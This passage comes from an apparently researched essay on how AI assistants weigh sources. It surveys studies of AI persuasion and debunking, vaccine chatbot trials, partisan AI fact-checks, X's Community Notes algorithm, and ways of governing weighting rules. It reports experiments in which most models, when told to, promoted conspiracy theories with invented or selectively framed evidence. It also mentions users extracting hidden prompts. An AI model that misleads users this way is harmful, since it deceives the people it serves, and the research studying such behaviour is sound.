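| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories the researchers told it to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The other models followed the instruction in most conversations. When Gemini argued for a theory, 89% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's. The researchers allowed every model to invent evidence, so these figures do not show how often the models make false claims in ordinary use.

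After the experiment, an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and people then believed the theory less than they had at the start. In a further test, people became much less willing to post in support of a theory after the AI argued against it, but only slightly more willing after it argued in favour.

The most important result for source weighting is that the accurate version of GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points, because it could choose true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leave out their context. An assistant could mislead people about Havana syndrome in the same way by reporting only what the journalists found, or only what the intelligence agencies concluded, and checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

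People's trust in AI rose after it made false arguments as well as true ones, so trust did not protect them. In the first experiment, it rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. That difference is small, and the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments found a difference in the opposite direction. Still, people did not come to distrust an AI that had just deceived them. A company that judged its assistant by whether users trusted it would not notice this failure.

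### Doubting a theory without trusting officials

Someone can give up a conspiracy theory and still distrust the official account. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discussing their own theories with a language model lowered participants' belief in them by about 7 points compared with discussing something else, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. The effect did not clearly differ by party.

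Trust in the official explanation barely changed. After the Trump shooting, the conversation did not significantly increase trust, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation yet. After Kirk's death, the conversation raised trust by about 5 points, but reading the list of facts had a statistically similar effect.

It is often right for people to become less sure of a plot without becoming sure that officials have told the whole story. When little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on facts and more on advice to wait for evidence, which should have this effect on a person who takes it.

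Evidence is mixed on whether the caution spreads to other events. Two months after the first experiment, police found a gunman on Trump's property. People who had discussed the earlier shooting with the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this attempt would be hidden from most people. But when the researchers repeated the experiment after Kirk's death, the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on belief in theories about a later church shooting in Michigan.

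### Hesitant parents and the HPV vaccine

Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes a trial, led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, that compared chatbots with standard written materials. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, said that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test". A control group that discusses cats and dogs is also a weak comparison, because people can already read leaflets and websites. The trial studied parents who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. Chatbots made the parents more willing to vaccinate, but no more so than the written materials did.

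According to the trial's registration on BiotechHunter, the chatbot used GPT-4o and talked to each parent for three minutes about their highest-rated worry. Other parents spent three minutes reading roughly 600 words from their own country's health authority (the CDC, Britain's National Health Service or the Public Health Agency of Canada).

ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that, among 1,297 parents, the official materials produced the largest immediate increase in willingness to vaccinate. After 45 days, only the parents who had read those materials were still more willing than those who had seen nothing. None of the groups reported more vaccinations, though 45 days may be too short for a parent to book an appointment.

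The official text worked on hesitant parents even though it came from health agencies, so hesitancy is a poor measure of distrust in institutions. A parent may be undecided simply because nobody has explained the vaccine. The result may also be out of date for Americans, because the trial ran in the spring of 2025, before the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism and lost much of its support among Democrats. A CDC leaflet, or a chatbot that quotes the CDC, might work less well now.

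The experiment also made people look at the leaflet, which they often don't do at home. A chatbot could work better for parents who would ask a question but never open a leaflet. LSHTM, a public health university in London, reports that a different chatbot for parents increased HPV vaccination among middle-school girls. That trial measured vaccination as well as intentions, so it is good evidence that chatbots can sometimes change behaviour. It is weaker evidence about sceptics, because it took place in China, where people report unusually high trust in institutions.

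### Whether naming an institution helps

Naming a respected institution generally makes a claim more convincing, whether or not the claim is true. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, and adding the name of BBC News made the messages more credible. KFF's October 2026 bulletin, *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles*, mentions research suggesting that people become more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources, and research suggesting that people may place more trust in conversational AI. If both are right, a chatbot that wrongly credits a claim to a health agency could be especially convincing.

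The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues gave 543 people corrections of misinformation. Corrections credited to a government health authority worked better than those credited to a chatbot or to nobody. Corrections that presented both sides also worked better than one-sided ones, which supports telling sceptics the evidence for their view before explaining why it falls short.

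An average can hide how sceptical people respond, and they matter most here. Suppose a CDC label raises belief in a claim by 10 points among the 70% of people who trust the agency, and lowers it by 10 among the other 30%. The average is a gain of 4 points, and readers of a study that reported only the average would conclude that the label helps.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found some evidence of such a split. People judged the accuracy of headlines that carried a credibility rating from either ChatGPT or GroundNews, a service that compares news outlets. Despite the paper's title, GroundNews had slightly more effect overall. But people discounted its ratings on headlines that did not fit their politics, while ChatGPT's ratings raised perceived accuracy either way. GroundNews is a private company, so people might react differently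 to ratings from a government agency.

Readers may not notice the source. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports that participants in a German experiment with 828 people often overlooked who had written a text about nutrition, and that knowing rarely changed their opinion of it. People probably pay more attention to the source when the subject is politically divisive.

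People who are sceptical of doctors do not uniformly prefer AI either. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 Americans the same health advice, attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, the advice's average credibility rating was 3.5 when attributed to the human, 3.2 for ChatGPT and 3.1 for the AI nurse. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18, and there was no such link for ChatGPT. By the study's estimates, someone would have to be about 2.5 standard deviations more sceptical than average, which very few people are, to rate the AI nurse as competent as the human.

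The study measured scepticism by asking people whether they understood their own health better than most doctors do, and whether home remedies often work better than prescriptions. Those attitudes are closer to self-reliance than to a belief that health agencies lie, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who distrust institutions.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, but people who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less. Those who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with, or they may have found poor sources. Liberals were more likely than others to check, so links alone may do little to reassure conservatives who distrust the press.

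An assistant can also use sources the person already trusts. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes a chatbot that draws on each user's preferred news outlets, chosen from ten across the political spectrum. The finding in the title is encouraging, but the method works only if at least one of the person's preferred outlets reported the matter correctly. It would have failed a reader in 2002 whose preferred newspapers had all relied on the same Iraqi defectors' false claims about weapons.

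### Partisans and AI fact-checks

Both Republicans and Democrats ask AI to check facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic. A request doesn't show that the user trusts the chatbot, because some users tag one mainly to mock the person who wrote the post.

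In the same research, professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This is a better result than Grok's reputation suggests, but it also supports a common complaint about fact-checking, because if three professionals often disagree about a post, a user has reason to doubt a confident verdict from any one of them.

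*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people accept fact-checks from the other political side. In the study, 705 Americans checked political headlines with two versions of GPT-5.1. One version could search only left-leaning outlets and took a left-leaning tone, while the other could search only right-leaning outlets and took a right-leaning tone. Participants saw examples of the outlets beforehand, such as the Guardian or Breitbart, and each citation had a coloured label.

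Both chatbots lowered trust in false headlines, even among people who disagreed with the chatbot's politics. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from a participant's own views, where trust rose less if the chatbot was also far from those views. For example, a conservative would tend to be harder to convince of a true story that suits the left if the chatbot confirming it leaned left.

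Both chatbots had instructions to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes or Reuters where possible, so they were less distinct than this suggests. Participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong or could not reach a verdict. They therefore accepted answers from the other side partly because they tended to accept any answer.

AI may even have an advantage with people who distrust the press. In an earlier experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, people with little trust in news organisations lost more trust in news when warning labels were credited to an AI than when they were credited to other sources. He and colleagues also cite research showing that fact-checks influence even people who say they distrust fact-checkers.

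That advantage depends on people thinking the AI is neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about a subject such as rent control or trade deficits. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources. The strongest version also included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

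Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. That warning also reduced the share who gave up the view completely from 34% to 22%. People who were warned stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more, but afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The warning affected Democrats and Republicans about equally, although more Republicans already thought ChatGPT was biased against them.

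The warning left most of the persuasive effect intact. But participants saw it once, from a stranger, whereas a voter may hear the same accusation from a favourite politician for years. The warning also reduced persuasion without offering any evidence about ChatGPT's particular answers. A company can therefore lose public confidence in its source-weighting policy even if the policy is sound, and it might keep that confidence even if the policy is bad.

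### Whether people think the rules are fair

None of these experiments measured whether people thought an assistant weighed sources by fair rules. The closest measure is whether people thought it was biased. In the study where AI promoted conspiracy theories, people rated the version that misled them as no more biased than the version that argued against the theory. Landrum and colleagues expected participants to see AI as less politically biased than a human nurse, but participants did not.

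Perceived bias is an incomplete measure of fairness. Someone who thinks an answer is neutral might object if they learned that the assistant never cites the BBC or is instructed to assume media bias. Someone else may think an answer is slanted but still accept the rule behind it.

Researchers could test perceived fairness directly by describing a rule, such as counting ten copies of a statement as one source, and asking people whether it is fair before they see any answers. They could then randomly assign each person an answer reached by that rule that either supports or contradicts the person's existing beliefs, and ask again. If people who distrust institutions still called the rule fair after it contradicted their beliefs, that would be good evidence that they accepted the rule itself and not just the answers they liked.

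## Who may set the weighting, and how

People can hardly judge whether a rule for weighing sources is fair until they know what answers it gives. Most proposals follow one of four rules: put official sources first, discount official and press accounts, weigh the evidence and explain the judgment, or let users choose their own sources.

### Four rules for the water question

Suppose a resident asks whether the water agency is hiding contamination. Based only on an unsupported accusation and the agency's denial, the probability of a cover-up is under 2%. When an insider produces documents, the probability rises to 46%.

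| Rule | Answer before the insider speaks | Answer afterwards | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official sources first | The agency says there is no contamination | The same, perhaps with a mention of an unconfirmed claim | Repeats official errors |
| Discount official and press accounts | The agency is probably hiding something | The same, more confidently | Believes whoever opposes institutions |
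| Weigh the evidence and state the grounds | A cover-up is very unlikely, and nobody has offered evidence of one | Unresolved; here is what the documents appear to show, and how to test your tap | Misjudges the evidence, or retreats into false balance |
| Let users choose their sources | Depends on the user's list | Changes only if a source on the list reports the documents | Self-confirming source lists |

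An assistant that puts official sources first gives a good answer before the insider speaks, and anyone can predict what it will say. But no document can change the answer until an official body accepts that document.

Discounting official and press accounts gains almost nothing here, because the agency's denial was already very weak evidence. The assistant would also lose a lot, since it would have to discount any confession by the agency, which would be some of the strongest evidence available, and any report from a newspaper that had checked the insider's documents.

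Of the four rules, only weighing the evidence gives a sensible answer in both cases, but it requires the user to trust the assistant's judgment. An assistant trying to look neutral may create false balance by giving the accusation and the denial equal space when the accusation has a 2% chance of being true. The reasons it gives may also differ from what produced the answer, just as models' stated preferences among invented sources sometimes contradicted their choices.

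Letting users choose their sources respects their independence, and it suits someone who wants to know what a particular newspaper has reported. But suppose a user suspects an agency of a cover-up and removes every source that doubts it, until all the remaining sources allege one. The user would have ended up with the same unanimous list if the agency were innocent, so the agreement is not evidence of a cover-up. An assistant could limit the damage by telling users when a source outside their list has evidence that would change the answer.

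### Who has the right to choose

AI companies currently set the weighting. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, described the process at Anthropic as fairly informal, with ordinary company discussions and "final deciders". Speaking in a personal capacity at Yale Law School in March 2026, he said that elected governments have a better claim to express the public's will than a focus group or a panel of experts. He added that American democracy could not represent everyone the models affect, and that giving governments sole control of powerful AI would itself invite tyranny.

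Governments also have a conflict of interest in setting source weights, because those weights determine how much their own statements count. America.gov stopped answering questions about the 2020 election soon after it contradicted the president.

Many political philosophers would ask whether the rule can be justified to the people who have to live with it. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that political power is legitimate only if citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality could all reasonably be expected to endorse its basic terms. This demand for public justification has some force for AI companies too, although they are not states and their users can leave. There are only a few leading assistants, and someone who never uses one still lives among people who do.

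One objection is that acceptance does not make anything true. Hannah Arendt argued in *Truth and Politics* (1967) that facts do not depend on agreement or consent. Most doctors once wrongly accepted that stress and acid caused ulcers. Rawls's account does not avoid the problem, because he allowed public argument to rely on common sense and on the conclusions of science when these are not controversial, and an assistant most needs a weighting rule when they are controversial.

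The best reply is to seek agreement on the rules for weighing sources and base the conclusion on the evidence. A defendant can accept that a court should give less weight to hearsay and still dispute the conviction. Similarly, the agency's staff and the residents could disagree about the water but agree that ten copies of a statement count once, that an accused party's denial counts for little, and that the assistant should show the documents it relies on.

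Some people will reject any rule that clears the agency. If their refusal counts, a few of them can block every rule. If it does not, somebody has to decide whose objections are reasonable, and that person holds much of the power that public justification was meant to share. One partial solution is to ask people to accept a rule before they know which side it will favour. Someone who accepted the rule and later objects only to the result has a weaker complaint.

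In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues propose basing documents like Claude's constitution on international human rights law, which has legitimacy in many countries. That would help protect a user's freedom to seek information, but human rights law does not settle whether a health agency or a dissenting doctor is right about a drug.

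A sceptical user who demands justification could ask whether they can see the rule, whether they can contest it, and whether it applies to the powerful as well as to them.

### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of the sources they have argued about most often. They rate each one, for example as "generally reliable" or "generally unreliable", and can "deprecate" a source, which means editors should normally not cite it. Each entry links to the discussions behind the rating. In 2017 the editors deprecated the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, citing poor fact-checking and fabrication.

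Anyone can start a new discussion, and a rating can apply to a single topic. In 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League, a prominent American group that fights antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Many Jewish organisations protested, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, does not set the ratings and did not overrule the editors. Whether or not this rating was right, it shows that editors can rate a powerful organisation as unreliable despite protests.

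The list has made Wikipedia a political target. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained to the foundation that editors rate CNN and MSNBC as reliable but Fox News as unreliable on politics and science. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticises it, has called for an end to source blacklists. The difference in ratings could reflect editors' bias or real differences in accuracy, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. The critics have a stronger case when they say that the editors are an unrepresentative group. Long discussions also favour people who have spare time and know Wikipedia's procedures well.

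In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to "identify and target" anonymous Wikipedia editors whom it accused of antisemitism. Cruz and Sanger were contesting the rule, while this plan threatened the people who apply it. A company that published the names of its AI assistant's raters could expose them to the same pressure.

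A list like Wikipedia's would be most useful to an assistant for deciding which outlets to search first. It would not help with the insider at the water agency, because the insider is not an outlet.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

X takes a different approach with Community Notes, which lets users attach short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm selects notes for publication based on agreement between raters who usually disagree, a method known as bridging, so a simple majority is not enough.

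The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a method that online shops and film services use to predict what a customer will like. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives these terms plain names. The general mood, μ, is how favourably people rate notes overall. Contributor friendliness, i_u, is how generously this user rates notes. Note helpfulness, i_n, is the note's appeal after the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's and the note's positions on the same line, so it is positive if they are on the same side and negative if on opposite sides.

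The algorithm sets all the numbers together so that its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It has no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on the positions, so the algorithm attributes a note's support to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note normally needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear.

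For example, suppose the general mood is 0.3, every user is equally friendly (i_u = 0), and there are 900 users at position −1 and 100 at position +1. Ignoring the penalties, two notes could come out like this:

| | Average rating from the 900 | Average rating from the 100 | Overall average | Note's position | Helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
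| Note B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |

Note B is more popular, but the algorithm can attribute this to the size of the larger camp. The prediction is 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0 for that camp and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the smaller one.

### The notes that nobody sees

Most notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024 and found that X displayed 10.0% of them. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, leaving about 7% visible. Notes on posts about health and politics disappeared more often. Once a note became visible, people who usually disagreed with its author arrived and voted it down.

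The share has not improved. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, later updated with data to June 2026) found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful", while 87.1% were stuck at "needs more ratings". These figures don't measure how many good corrections X suppresses, because many of the hidden notes may be duplicates or wrong.

A case from June 2026 is better evidence of a problem. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before it added Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt had received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*,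 DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes corrected it, but X displayed none of them, even though a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration had also called the claim false.

DiResta concludes that the system may test whether people who disagree can agree on a note, rather than whether a claim is true. This is Arendt's objection in practice, because a faction committed to a false claim could block the correction by refusing to accept the official count. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found the same weakness on polarising subjects across 13 countries.

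An assistant that copied this rule would say nothing about the vote count, or would present both positions as open. It would do better to judge the facts by the evidence, and use bridging only to choose its wording or to choose among accurate explanations.

### Trust in institutions as a separate divide

The algorithm places everyone on a single line, which roughly matches left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and allowed a second line. The second line cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third cut it by only 0.3%. Notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lay furthest out on the second line, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions.

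They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. So even when left and right agree about a note, it rarely appears if people who trust institutions disagree about it with people who distrust them.

Nobody surveyed the raters, so the label "trust in institutions" is an interpretation, and some of the unpublished notes may have been of lower quality. Still, the result suggests that a company testing an assistant's source-weighting policy on equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could miss the disagreement that matters most here, between people who trust institutions and people who don't. It would need to recruit people who distrust health agencies and the press, whatever their party.

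### Whether people trust the notes

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans a set of posts. Some participants saw misleading posts with a bare warning from expert fact-checkers, some with a bare warning from ordinary users, and some with a real community note that explained the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the users' warning and 0.63 for the note. Trust in the notes averaged 0.58 among Trump supporters and 0.68 among Biden supporters.

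People therefore trusted the explanation, but no more because it came from the crowd. This fits the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which people were persuaded mostly by facts. The study did not include a full explanation written by experts, so it can't show whether that would have worked as well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The trust consensus paradox* also found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, though it criticised them as slow and weak on polarising subjects.

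The community also writes a shrinking share of the notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May. People still rate the notes, and they often prefer the AI-written ones. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of notes by AI writers and 8.9% of those by humans.

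For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human ones on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. An AI can evidently write corrections that people on both sides find helpful, but its advantage nearly vanished among right-leaning raters, who are on average the most suspicious of fact-checking.

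### Whether X's rule binds everyone

X publishes the algorithm's code and the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. Other platforms release much less. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board 1* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, objects that Meta and TikTok copied the system without releasing comparable data. Meta said it had published about 6% of its notes, but outsiders cannot check which notes it left out or why.

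Users can contest a note on X by rating it, but their influence is unequal because a small group casts a disproportionate share of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that this group is considerably more polarised than other contributors.

X also rewards agreement with the eventual result. Since September 2022, contributors have had to build a record of ratings that match the outcome before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. The researchers think people conformed to keep their privileges, though some may instead have learned to rate more fairly. The policy may not explain the whole change, because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and opened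 the programme to many more people. Still, a company that makes an AI assistant would risk losing the independent judgment it needed if it chose raters by how often they agreed with the majority.

The system applies to powerful people, including Musk, whose posts have received notes. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted claims about the Ukrainian president's popularity, Musk wrote that governments and legacy media were gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. An owner can always change the rule, but because the code is public, outsiders have a good chance of noticing.

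### Asking the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The last of these subjects matters a great deal to users who distrust institutions.

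OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants had to read English. Its staff then decided which suggestions to adopt, and the company was less willing to change rules with higher authority. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. Its commitment was similarly limited in 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 Americans about AI risks. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to take part in a discussion and to consider and respond to the results, without promising to follow them.

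*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow a constitution based on public input. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Polis groups people by how they vote, so the researchers could find statements that every group supported and turn them into the constitution.

One of the resulting principles favoured balanced and objective information that reflects all sides. Most people would probably agree with that in the abstract. An assistant that applied it literally to the water question before the insider spoke would create false balance, since one side had no evidence. People who vote on a short principle don't see how it would affect particular answers, so companies should also show them worked cases.

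Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models, but the company chose which principle to take. A stronger process would select participants by lot, ensure that they include people who distrust institutions, and give them all time to examine cases. The company would commit in advance either to adopt their source-weighting rule or to publish its reasons for refusing.

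### Published rules and change logs

A published rule makes it easier to tell a mistake from a policy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that the company had put the text in the public domain and would publish new versions on GitHub, where readers can compare them line by line. OpenAI also publishes tests of how well its models comply with the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and outsiders can send comments, but OpenAI staff approve the final text.

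Carlsmith thinks public notice of changes can restrain a company. If Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with an instruction to obey its chief executive, the public would see the change and could protest. But he concedes that the company might hide the change, or that the protest might achieve nothing.

He also points out that the text leaves out a lot, including the training data and some training methods, and that readers could not tell from it whether a secret password switched the rules off. Mor and colleagues object that Anthropic says little about the more specific guidelines beneath the constitution, which might, for example, set limits on medical advice. Those guidelines could matter more to a worried parent than a general commitment to follow the evidence.

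Published system prompts are more specific, but a user can't tell whether they are complete. Anthropic once left the search instructions out of its published prompts. The most useful log would record every change that affects source weighting, including changes to search and licensing, with the date, the reason and the approver for each.

### Outside audits

Audits can test what an assistant does, regardless of its rules. A list of false claims can't measure deference to official sources, so an auditor should also use pairs of questions with otherwise identical evidence. In one, a private company accuses an agency of something and the agency denies it. In the other, the agency accuses the company and the company denies it. The assistant should treat the two denials alike unless it can give a reason not to.

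The auditor should also repeat the test. With 400 comparable questions, the share of answers that side with the agency has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Weekly tests would therefore reveal a sudden shift of 10 points, but not one of 2 points. A record of such results would have helped reporters judge the refusals on America.gov.

Who writes the test questions matters as much as how many there are. Critics and defenders of public institutions could agree on a set that includes cases where officials turned out to be wrong. If both groups accepted the test before they saw the results, neither could easily dismiss it afterwards. A single auditor that sells its services to AI companies would find it much harder to persuade a sceptic.

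| Procedure | Can I see the rule? | Can I contest it? | Does it bind the powerful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's source list | Yes, with the discussions behind it | Yes, though experienced editors have an advantage | Largely; the site's owner does not set ratings |
| Community Notes on X | Yes, including code and ratings | Yes, by rating notes, though X rewards agreement | Partly; it applies to the owner, who can change it |
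| Public input exercises | Partly | Only if selected, and on prompts or topics the organisers set | No; the company decides what to adopt |
| Published rules and prompts | Partly; training data and some guidelines stay private | By comment or public criticism | Weakly; the company can rewrite them |
| Outside audits | They reveal behaviour, which may differ from the rule | Yes, if the questions and answers are public | Only if a law or contract attaches consequences |

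The procedures with the best track records on these questions, Wikipedia's list and Community Notes, don't weigh evidence for a particular claim the way an assistant must. An assistant company could still keep public records and hold open discussions, as they do. None of the procedures gives users a veto over the owner, which would take a law or a binding contract.

### Whether openness helps manipulators

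Companies have a serious reason to keep some of this secret. If a seller of fake medicine knows that an assistant trusts sites with a named medical reviewer, the seller will invent a reviewer. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated groups could exploit a weakness in the published Community Notes algorithm. But the open code and data also let the researchers find that weakness, and X has since introduced countermeasures.

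Keeping the weighting rule secret protects less against manipulation than it appears to. Users have repeatedly extracted hidden prompts, and a determined manipulator can learn an assistant's preferences by asking it thousands of questions. Ordinary users don't have time for that, so secrecy may hide the rule from them while barely slowing down a government or a marketing firm.

Some rules are also harder to exploit than others. If an assistant relies on a particular list of websites, a manipulator who knows the list can buy one of the sites or imitate it. A manipulator has to do more when the assistant requires two independent witnesses and a document, because he must produce them or fake them well enough to survive checking. Mor and colleagues make a related point about law, that people can get around a precise rule more easily than a broad standard, but a broad standard gives more power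 to whoever applies it.

A company can publish how it weighs sources without publishing how it detects fake ones. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax rules but not how they choose which returns to inspect. To keep the company from hiding political preferences in the secret part, outside auditors should be able to examine it and report whether it does anything besides catch fakes.
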